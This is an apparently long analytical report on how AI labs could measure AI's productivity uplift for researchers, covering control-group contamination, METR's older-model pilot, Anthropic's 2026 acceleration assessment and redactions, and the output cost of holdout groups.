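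The lab could instead give control teams a frozen copy of the code from the first day, but this would make AI look more useful than it is, because those teams would also miss improvements their colleagues would have made without AI. Suppose colleagues' improvements to the shared code raise everyone's output by 5% over the trial, and would have raised it by 3% if those colleagues had worked without AI. The control group should lose only the difference of two percentage points, but with the frozen copy it loses all five. It would be better to run the trial on separate projects that share little code, if the lab has enough of them.

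### What logs can and cannot show

A lab can log who opened one of its own coding agents, when, on which project and with what instructions. If someone in the control group starts using the agent, the lab will know and can remind them of the rules. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that uplift studies produce unusually rich records of this kind, which help researchers check afterwards what participants did.

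Labs have much poorer records of the use of tools they don't run. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, while 42% used tools from their employer. If a control researcher describes a problem to a chatbot on a personal phone and types in the answer, the company's logs don't record it. A control researcher can also ask a colleague in the treatment group to run the agent for them, and the log then shows only the colleague's name.

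These gaps bias the estimated complier effect as well as the count of rule-breakers. The logs record nearly all AI use in the treatment group, where people have no reason to hide it, but miss some in the control group, where people do. In the earlier example, 80% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group used AI, and the intent-to-treat effect was two experiments a month. The correct complier effect was therefore 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. If the logs caught only half the control group's users, the lab would see a difference in AI use of 65 percentage points instead of 50 and estimate an effect of about 3.1. The intent-to-treat effect would stay at two, since its calculation doesn't use the logs.

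Logs can also make researchers who followed the rules look as if they broke them. A code editor may record a suggestion that the researcher never read, and a session spent testing a new model may look just like one spent getting help from it. The lab could read the transcripts to tell these sessions apart, but researchers may resent this, and some would move their questions to a private account.

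Even a complete log records only that someone used AI, not how much it helped. One question that reveals the cause of a failed training run could save a week, while a hundred requests to reformat charts might save an hour. In the biology trial, growing cells was the only task with enough successes to compare them with model use, and people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at it.

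### Why removing violators can bias the result

Some practitioners recommended monitoring the control group and removing anyone who breaks the rules. Like the per-protocol analysis described earlier, this can undo the random assignment, because the treatment group still includes people who would have cheated under a ban.

Suppose AI has no effect on output. In each group of 100 researchers, 80 complete ten experiments a month and 20 driven ones complete 15, so both groups average 11. The 20 driven researchers in the control group use AI to keep up with their colleagues, and the lab removes them. The control average falls to ten while the treatment average stays at 11, so AI appears to raise output by 10%. If the 20 rule-breakers were instead struggling researchers who completed five experiments each, both groups would average nine. Removing the rule-breakers would raise the control average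 to ten, and AI would appear to reduce output by 10%.

Removing violators does little harm when they are as rare as in the biology trial, but it could determine the result in a lab where a third of the control group used AI.

Hong and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis, which excluded people for poor attendance but not for using AI. It kept 64 people in each group, most of whom had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among everyone in the lottery, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the control group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the regular attenders, 80% and 63% succeeded, a significant difference (P = 0.025).

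These exclusions probably did not mislead anyone by much. The published counts imply that two of the 13 people dropped from the AI group had succeeded, as had two of the 12 dropped from the control group. Before the exclusions, AI users were about 1.25 times as likely as control participants to succeed, and afterwards they were 1.28 times as likely. But a hurried reader would have concluded "no significant effect" before the exclusions and "significant effect" after them, which is why researchers should decide on exclusions before they see the results.

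A lab has two better options than removing violators. It can keep them in their assigned groups and use their violations to estimate the compliance gap. Or it can ask all volunteers to work without AI for a week or two before the lottery and admit only those who manage it. This screening removes likely violators from both groups equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But the result then applies only to people who can tolerate working without AI, which may exclude the researchers who benefit from it most.

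### Making it easier to comply and to confess

Another suggestion was an amnesty after the study, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. The practitioners saw it as a way to find out whose data to exclude. Using the admissions to estimate how many people used AI would be more useful and would avoid the bias just described.

In a lab, the people running the trial may also be the participants' employers, so participants may find it harder to believe that they won't be penalized for admitting they used AI. An outside evaluator could collect their answers and give the lab only totals. Asking every week would also help, since few people can remember two months later how often they used a chatbot.

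The lab can use its logs to gauge how honest the answers are. Suppose the logs show ten control researchers used the company's agent, and six of them admit it. Another 12 people admit to using an outside chatbot. If people are equally honest about both, the real number of outside users is about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. It is probably higher, because people are more likely to admit use when they know the company has records of it.

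Several practitioners preferred to give people reasons to comply instead of relying on detection. Paskov and colleagues point out, however, that strong rewards for performance make a trial more realistic but also give control participants a reason to cheat. AI researchers already have such rewards, because their reputation and promotion depend on results. Almost half of the employees in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey worried about being left behind if they did not use AI at work, and a researcher whose colleagues all have AI agents could reasonably worry more.

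A lab could ease the pressure by leaving the trial months out of performance reviews and extending deadlines, but it would have to do this for both groups. If only control researchers got longer deadlines, they might work less intensely, and the trial would mix the effect of AI with that of a more relaxed schedule. Even with equal treatment, both groups might work less hard than usual, so their output could differ from that of a normal month. A bonus for following the assigned condition, whatever the results, would interfere less with the work. But the lab should not withdraw it from people who admit to breaking the rules, because that would give them a financial reason to hide it.

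## Withholding only the newest model: METR's fixed-task pilot

A lab could avoid much of this policing by letting the control group use older models and withholding only the newest one. The control group would then not have to work without AI, a requirement that deterred developers from taking part in METR's second trial. However, the lab would learn how much better the newest model is than older ones, rather than how much AI helps compared with no AI.

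### How the pilot worked

Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud of METR tried this in the fixed-task pilot, which they described in a research note on 30 November 2026. They randomly assigned each participant to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further on new examples) run faster.

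Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-times speed-up. This is a first estimate from a single task, and METR's research notes get less review than its research posts.

Counting only active human time, which presumably leaves out time spent waiting for the AI, avoids the timing problem in METR's second developer trial. But a model that works alone for longer can look faster on this measure even when it uses more computing power and the task takes more total time. A lab short of computing power would want to know both the computing power used and the total time.

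The 1.8 speed-up compares how long the two groups took to reach the same result, not how fast their final scripts ran. Suppose participants with Opus 4.6 cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 30 in eight hours. Those with Fable 5 would get there in 4.4 hours, but might reach only 27 minutes by the end, because they had already made the easy improvements. Their final script would then be just 10% quicker than the other group's. The speed-up could also have been different if the trial had lasted four or 20 hours.

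Running time is easy to measure, but a lab also needs code that its staff can maintain. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a Spanish version of its index of research notes, summarises an earlier finding that project maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

### Why people may accept an older model

One developer in METR's second trial kept tasks out of the study if they would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. Suppose a trial withholds only the newest model, which is 1.8 times as fast as the one before. A task that takes two hours with the newest model then takes 3.6 hours with the older one. The developer risks losing 1.6 hours instead of 18, and so has much less reason to keep the task out.

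The control group also has less reason to cheat, though someone assigned Opus 4.6 could still open Fable 5 on a personal account. If people with the newer model get 1.8 times as much done per hour, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's average output rises from 1 to 1.16 and the measured speed-up falls to 1.55. A lab that tests a model before releasing it has an advantage over outside evaluators, because researchers in the control group can't get that model anywhere else. They could still use a competitor's model that is nearly as good.

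A lab could even hide which model each person has. It can't do this with a no-AI control, because people notice whether they have AI. Researchers who don't know they have the older model are less likely to get discouraged or to work harder to prove a point, although heavy users might recognise a model from its typical outputs.

The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people are less likely to refuse or cheat when given an older model than when AI is banned. It did prevent participants from holding back their most AI-friendly work, but only because everyone had the same task, which would also work with a no-AI control group.

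Withholding only the newest model also leaves a smaller effect to detect. Suppose the older model makes people 1.8 times as fast as they are without AI, and the newer one makes them 1.8 times as fast again. On a log scale, the newer model's gain over the older one is half its gain over no AI, so by the earlier rule of thumb, detecting it takes four times as many people. But a no-AI control would also need four times as many people if its compliance gap fell to 50 percentage points, so an older-model control may be no less precise in a lab where many people would break a ban on AI.

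### When everyone lost the newer model

A US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable from 12 June until 1 July 2026, so Claude Code users who had relied on it had to use older models, usually Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's AI-generated article *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports on a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard that used the shutdown as a natural experiment. Developers' merge rates barely changed. Five model upgrades during 2026 also brought no reliable rise in merged work, while adopting a coding agent in the first place made a much larger difference.

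This does not contradict METR's result. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so these developers may have lost less than the pilot's control group did. The amount of work merged also depends on how quickly colleagues review it, and some of the work merged in those weeks was probably written before the shutdown. Some developers may have switched to another company's tools. Developers were not randomly chosen to lose access, so other changes during the same weeks could have hidden an effect.

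Still, Hua's findings are a reason not to assume that a speed-up of 1.8 on one script leads to 1.8 times as much finished work. They also suggest that the largest gain may come from going from no agent to some agent, which can't be measured by comparing the newest model with an older one.

### Multiplying one step by the next

If a later model gave another speed-up of 1.8 over Fable 5, it would seem to make people 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 times as fast as they were with Opus 4.6. A lab could keep adding steps as new models appeared:

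total speed-up = (first model vs no AI) × (second model vs first) × (third model vs second) × …

The first factor must still come from a comparison with no AI. In METR's early-2025 trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, which corresponds to a factor of 0.84. Two later steps of 1.8 each would bring the total to 2.7. If the first factor were 1.5, the total would be 4.9. A lab therefore needs at least one good no-AI control, or it has to accept a total that starts from an early model.

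The product can also mislead because people change what they work on. Suppose a researcher using the older model spends a 40-hour week on ten analyses, which take three hours each, and one interactive chart, which takes ten hours. With the newer model, each analysis or chart takes two hours, so the same work takes 22 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. But because charts now take so much less time, the researcher makes ten a week along with the ten analyses. That work takes 40 hours with the newer model and would have taken 130 with the older one, a speed-up of 3.25.

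The value of the researcher's work has probably risen by an amount between the two, because nine extra charts were not worth 90 hours before. METR's paper "Task Substitution and Uplift" also puts the gain in overall value between a smaller gain on old tasks and a larger one on new tasks, according to a machine-written summary, *METR paper differentiates AI productivity uplift across old, new, and value-based tasks*. The paper compares this to price indices, where measured inflation depends on whether statisticians price last year's shopping or this year's. A lab that always tested models on the work people had just begun doing with them would overstate the total gain, and the error would grow with each new model.

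Even if the tasks stay the same, a speed-up on coding is not a speed-up of research as a whole. Kwa gives a formula for the gain in a researcher's total output, U, when coding becomes g times as fast:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before the speed-up, and σ measures how easily they can substitute code for other work. Every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions when σ is zero, and the formula reduces to the Cobb-Douglas case used earlier when σ is one. Kwa applies the formula to the change from no AI to AI, but it works equally well for the change from one model to the next if β is the share of time spent coding with the older model.

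If researchers spend half their time coding with the older model, two steps of 1.8 on coding raise their output by these factors:

| σ | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.19 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.51 | 2.12 |

In the top row, ten hours of research consist of five hours of coding and five of other work. The first step cuts the coding to 2.8 hours and the second to 1.5, but the other work still takes five hours. The second model improves coding as much as the first, but it adds less because there is less coding time left to save. In the bottom row, researchers shift towards coding as it gets faster, so the second step adds more. In every row the total is well below 3.24.

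People's skills also change between trials. Suppose researchers learn to delegate whole jobs to an agent instead of single functions, and this makes them 1.2 times as fast with any model. If they learn this between the first trial and the second, neither trial will measure the gain, because both groups in each trial work the same way. The true total would be 3.24 × 1.2, or about 3.9. The opposite error can also occur. If people have forgotten how to get good results from an older model, they would do worse with it than when it was new, and the newer model would look better than it is.

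Random errors accumulate too. If each speed-up of 1.8 had a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 2.5 (a made-up range), the interval for the product would run from about 2.0 to 5.1.

A lab could check the multiplication by keeping one old model in several trials. When it tested a third model, it could give some participants Opus 4.6 and see whether the direct comparison came close to 3.24. This might add little to the cost. METR (2026), in its lessons from the biology trial, notes that most costs are fixed and that adding another AI model is straightforward once a study has recruited its participants. But the lab would have to recruit more people or accept smaller groups and a less precise result.

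*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing each new model directly with unaided work. Researchers would estimate how long a person without AI would need for each task in a fixed set, then time engineers doing the tasks with the latest model. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated to take 80 hours without AI. The post estimates that testing 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI would cost around $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times that for experts in a field such as AI research.

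This method slows work little because nobody works without AI, but the time the task would take without AI is then an estimate. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours to write by hand, the speed-up is half as large as reported. The same mistake would affect every model tested on that task, so the method should be more reliable for comparing models than for measuring the total gain from using AI.

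### Economists who keep a general-purpose assistant

A control group can also keep general AI tools and go without a specialised one. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, registered such a trial with PhD students and junior economists. Half will get a tool that gives detailed, structured feedback on research papers, and the other half will get feedback from a general-purpose AI. Over about two years, Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla plan to compare how many papers each group submits and publishes, and how satisfied participants are with their jobs and work-life balance.

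To limit contamination, each participant gets a personal link to their assigned tool, and the platform blocks simultaneous logins from different internet addresses. These measures won't stop someone from running a friend's draft through the tool. The control group knows it will get the tool later, which gives people less reason to seek it out early but may give some of them a reason to delay submitting a paper until they can use it.

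The first plan was for 128 participants, enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla calculated that detecting a fifth of a standard deviation would take 786. An effect that small seems quite possible, since a good general-purpose assistant can already comment on a draft. In April 2026 they raised the target to 504, mainly to compare the tool's effect on PhD students with its effect on junior economists. By the earlier rule of thumb, a trial of that size could detect an overall difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

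The trial is due to run until 2028, and general-purpose assistants will probably improve a lot before then. If the control group's assistant improves faster than the specialised tool, the difference between the groups will shrink even if the tool remains just as useful. An AI lab can avoid this by keeping the control group on one version of an older model, as METR did with Opus 4.6, but in a long trial that version falls further behind what researchers could use elsewhere.

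## Anthropic in 2026: judging acceleration from other evidence

Withholding only the newest model from a control group shows how much that model adds over earlier ones. In 2026 Anthropic needed to know the total gain from AI, because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic and METR, its outside evaluator, judged the gain from benchmark scores, staff surveys, interviews, and records of code and computing power.

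### What METR could examine

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

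METR also learned when each unreleased model became available to most employees. A model can speed up research long before its public release, so using release dates would have assigned some of the progress to the wrong months. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

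Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic supplied. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) The list includes training metrics, scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and "AI speedup analyses". It does not name a randomized trial, but an "AI speedup analysis" could be one, so the list does not show whether Anthropic has ever compared researchers working with and without AI.

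### How much faster

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

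The estimated acceleration also depends on where the analyst splits the trend. In April 2026 Anthropic fitted a similar trend to its models up to Claude Mythos Preview. With the split at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the split one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. So few models came after the later split that one strong model could determine the slope.

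Unreleased models helped with that problem. As Mowshowitz points out, the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The later internal models make a lasting change more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

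Progress has probably sped up, but the benchmark evidence cannot show whether the acceleration is modest or very large. The evidence is also weakest for open-ended research, where results are hard to grade.

### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this means it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore makes it 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be, rather than twice as fast. If AI caused only half of the increase, that factor would be about 1.3.

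Interviews provided some of the evidence on causes. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, and that with AI they now try many more. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but the account doesn't show how many of the extra experiments were worth running. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

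METR thinks that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic seems to have taken a similar view in April 2026. A passage that andsoitis shared on a copy of the forum Hacker News, apparently from the company's assessment of Mythos Preview, attributes the acceleration to specific human research advances, made without meaningful help from the models then available. METR thinks AI had become the main cause by October.

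METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but hiring, human ideas and experimental compute remain possible causes. Experimental compute is the reason Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share is lower. METR may have good reasons for favoring AI over these other explanations, but Cotra, who works at METR and did not take part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

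### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how AI benefits them. Its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, included a survey of heavy users. They reported a median gain of two times and a mean above three, according to a thread by the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk that wunan quoted in *wunan's shortform* on LessWrong. A mean that far above the median implies a few people reported very large gains. Wijk suspected the numbers were inflated.

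Anthropic used the survey behind the February 2026 risk report for a different purpose, to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Its tests of research tasks had become too easy to settle the question. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied mainly on answers from 16 staff. That is a very small sample for ruling something out. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all gave the same answer, as many as 17% of the wider staff could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level.

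In May, METR criticised the survey's coarse answer options as well as its sample size and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The review's executive summary recommends a larger survey with better questions and other sources of evidence that could give earlier warning, but not a controlled comparison.

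In April 2026 Anthropic published a much higher figure, a fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined this figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical employees lost all AI assistance but did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

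Anthropic said in the same month that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Whether the two statements conflict depends on how much a lab speeds up when its researchers work faster. With Kwa's exponent of 0.55, researchers who work four times as fast make research 2.1 times as fast. Under Cotra's assumptions, algorithms would improve twice as fast, but progress from bigger training runs would not speed up, so overall progress would be about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

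By October, staff in informal emoji polls on Slack put their average gain from the best internal model at about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra finds that it fits her own calculation surprisingly well. She starts from the four- to ninefold gain needed to double progress and raises it to about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and further advances take more work. But she calls her figure very uncertain, and a poll result of six or 15 times would have seemed to fit almost as well.

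The apparent rapid climb from 2 to 4 to 12 may not be real, because Anthropic used different methods each time. Exaggeration would cancel out if people exaggerated by the same factor each time, but that would require similar people to answer the same question in the same way. METR's first developer trial is another reason for caution, since its participants felt faster while working more slowly.

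### The dispute over eight times as much code

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code does not rely on anyone's impression of their own speed. Kwa's basic calculation, which turned it into a 2.8-fold rise in research output, fixed σ, the ease of substituting code for other work, at one. Nobody knows the true value for AI research, so Kwa checked others by combining the earlier formula for U with a second equation:

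rise in code output = g^σ × U^(1 − σ)

As before, g is the speed-up in coding and U the gain in total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold rise in code gives:

| σ | Coding speed-up (g) | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Rise in research output (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so they need a very large coding speed-up to produce eight times as much. When it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The differences in coding time and speed-up nearly cancel, so the answer is close to 2.8 in every row.

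The calculation is sound, but it treats every line of new code as equivalent to an old one. Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. One of them, Nate Rush, suggested that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that about half the code might have very little value. The eightfold rise would then mean 8 ÷ (1.5 × 2), or about 2.7 times as much useful code. With σ at one, research output would be multiplied by the square root of that, or about 1.6. Raising this to the power of 0.55, as before, would make the lab's research 1.3 times as fast on Rush's numbers, compared with 1.8 times on Kwa's.

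Kwa answers the point about length by citing when the rise happened. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and 5.8 times in early 2026. Newer models don't seem much wordier than those of late 2025, so longer code probably explains little of the later growth. The timing is a weaker answer to the point about value, because people write more marginal code when code takes less effort. The formula partly accounts for this by making each extra line worth less, but only if researchers divide their time sensibly. Some may write more code just because AI has made it more fun.

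The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. In a 2025 discussion on Redwood Research's blog, the author guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because much of the extra code would have little value. A reader objected that good organisations hold developers responsible for what they merge. That should keep out bad code, but not necessarily working code of little value.

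Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes, among other measures, tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. This measure has a similar limit. It helps show how far humans remain in charge, but a lab could hand most research steps to AI and still wait just as long for experiments to finish.

### When Anthropic said it had met its threshold

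Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains them, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI and not from computing power or other inputs. METR uses a slightly different baseline, Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was higher than that average, a doubling by METR's measure would fall short of the policy's threshold.

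In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because the difference between 1.97 and two is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

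In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic's stock-market flotation documents said that it might "imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, expecting a doubling is enough, so Anthropic did not have to establish how much its existing models had sped up its research.

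### What a holdout group would have added

The evidence is weakest for the inference from "Anthropic is improving faster" to "AI is the reason", and a control group would have helped most there. Suppose Anthropic had randomly chosen some researchers to work without AI for a month in autumn 2026. Hiring and new human ideas would have affected both groups alike, and so would experimental compute if the lab had given each group the same amount. A difference in output would then have been good evidence of AI's effect, if most of the control group had complied.

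METR's judgment implies a rough prediction for such a trial. If AI makes the lab 1.7 times as fast, a power of 0.55 means researchers with AI should get about 2.5 times as much done as those without. Cotra's assumptions, which treat training compute separately, require a factor of roughly 3.7 to 4.6. A measured factor of 1.3 would have made the 80% figure hard to defend, while a factor of four would have supported it.

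The trial would not have determined AI's share exactly, because converting researchers' output into the lab's speed would still require an assumption. If the right exponent were 0.3, researchers who got 2.5 times as much done would make research only 1.3 times as fast. Measuring that exponent is a separate problem, since it depends on how long researchers wait for computing power to test good ideas.

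Researchers in the control group would also have kept some of AI's benefits, such as training code that agents had already improved, so the trial would probably have understated AI's total benefit. It would have missed any work that AI does without a researcher directing it. Staff told METR of early signs of such work in parts of model training. A trial in October could not have shown why progress sped up a year earlier, or how much faster research would become with the future models on which Anthropic based its announcement.

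### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

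Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended the redactions by saying that publishing the details could hurt Anthropic's business and help competitors speed up their own research. That is credible for data on training methods, which a competitor could copy, but less obvious for a holdout result, because the percentage difference between two groups reveals little about how a lab trains its models.

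Full publication would have let other experts test METR's reading against their own, but it would not have ended the argument. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would at least let more than one outside group examine the same evidence.

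## What a holdout group would cost a lab, and whether a lab would accept one

The obvious objection to having some of Anthropic's researchers work without AI for a month is that the company would get less research done. A lab can roughly estimate that loss in advance, and for a small control group it is a few days of work. But the estimate can be badly wrong if the lottery picks a team that everyone else depends on, and it doesn't account for how researchers would react.

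### How much output a lab would lose

Suppose AI tools multiply each researcher's output by m. Someone who loses the tools produces 1/m of their usual output, a loss of 1 − 1/m. If a share h of the lab's researchers works without the tools, then

share of the lab's output lost = h × (1 − 1/m)

If a lab withholds AI tools from 10% of its researchers for three months, and the tools double a researcher's output (m = 2), the lab loses 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of its output. Over 91 days, that is about 4.6 days of the whole lab's work. If m is only 1.2, the loss is 1.5 days.

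| m | Share of output lost | Days of researchers' output lost | Days of research progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 5.0% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 9.2% | 8.3 | 4.7 |

The last column accounts for research also needing computing power. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. A holdout group doesn't reduce the lab's computing power, and colleagues can use whatever the control group leaves idle. A 5% fall in researchers' output therefore slows progress by only 1 − 0.95^0.55, or about 2.8%.

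The more the tools raise output, the more a lab loses by withholding them. That increase is what the lab is trying to measure, so it can't know the loss exactly beforehand, but it can calculate an upper limit. If a lab held out 10% of its researchers for three months and they produced nothing, it would lose 9.1 days of output. The bottom two rows of the table use the gains that Anthropic's staff reported in April and October 2026, and the loss in the last row is only slightly larger than in the row above it.

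A large effect is also easier to detect, so the lab needs fewer people. Suppose researchers' output has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log scale. By the earlier rule of thumb, if the tools multiply output by 1.2, detecting the effect takes about 120 people in the control group, who lose as much output as 20 researchers produce. If the tools double output, it takes only about eight people, who lose the output of four. But if the lab wants an estimate precise enough to tell a factor of 2 from a factor of 2.4, it again needs about 120 people, who lose the output of 60.

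Noncompliance reduces the output a lab loses per person in the control group, but it raises the total loss needed to reach a given precision. If half the control group keeps using AI, the lab loses half as much output per person. But the gap in AI use between the two groups is then only 50 percentage points, so the trial needs four times as many people for the same precision, and the total loss doubles.

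### When one team holds up the others

The formula assumes that the lab's output is the sum of each person's output, so when a team works at half speed, the lab loses half of that team's usual output. The loss is larger when other teams are waiting for that team's work.

Suppose a lab has 40 equal teams, and one of them is preparing the data for the next model. The job takes eight weeks with AI and 16 without it. During a 13-week trial without AI, the team does work that would take 6.5 weeks with AI, so it needs another 1.5 weeks with AI to finish. According to the formula, the lab has lost about 1.1 days of output. But if training can't start without the data, the new model is 6.5 weeks late.

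The formula can also overstate the cost. A team that would have finished a month before anyone needed its work could lose AI for a while without delaying anything.

The lab could exempt its critical teams before the lottery. The comparison among the remaining teams would still be fair, but it wouldn't cover the lab's most urgent work. Firms in the Microsoft 365 trial accepted the same limitation when they excluded their highest-priority workers. Exempting a team after the lottery has assigned it to the control group is worse, because only the control group then loses its critical teams. Managers might also help a late control team by lending it people from the treatment group, which would shorten the delay but hide part of AI's effect.

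### What researchers would want in return

In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep access to AI tools for one month, which gives a rough idea of how much people would mind losing it. For a researcher earning $40,000 a month, that would be $11,600, assuming the percentage refers to the same month's pay. Compensating 100 such researchers for three months would cost about $3.5 million, which a frontier lab could easily afford.

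METR considers this evidence weak. It didn't know respondents' salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location. The answers varied widely, and some people offered more than their estimated wage. Employees are also poor judges of what AI is worth to a company, because the employer gets most of the benefit. Someone who does twice as much work with AI might sensibly refuse to pay anything for it, since their salary would be the same without it.

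Two further problems make the 29% figure a risky basis for a budget. METR calls its measure "willingness to accept", which normally means the payment people would demand to give something up, but describes the answers as what people would pay to keep their tools. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to keep it, and a lab would have to pay the higher amount. An offer at the median price would also attract only about half the researchers, probably those who value AI least.

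METR suggests that a future survey could actually take away respondents' AI access for a month with some probability. Using a standard method from economics, a lab could ask each researcher for the smallest payment they would accept for a month without AI, then draw an offer at random between $0 and $20,000. Anyone who asked for no more than the offer would receive the offered amount and lose access. Researchers would have good reason to answer honestly, because exaggerating wouldn't raise the payment and could make them miss an offer they would have been glad to take.

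This procedure would also produce a control group. A researcher who asks for $5,000 has a 75% chance of losing access, and one who asks for $15,000 has a 25% chance. Among people who name the same price, chance alone decides who works without AI, so the lab can compare the output of those who lose access with that of those who keep it. If AI helped people who named higher prices more, the lab would have some basis for guessing its effect on people who refuse every offer. In METR's second developer trial, people who refused to work without AI provided no such information.

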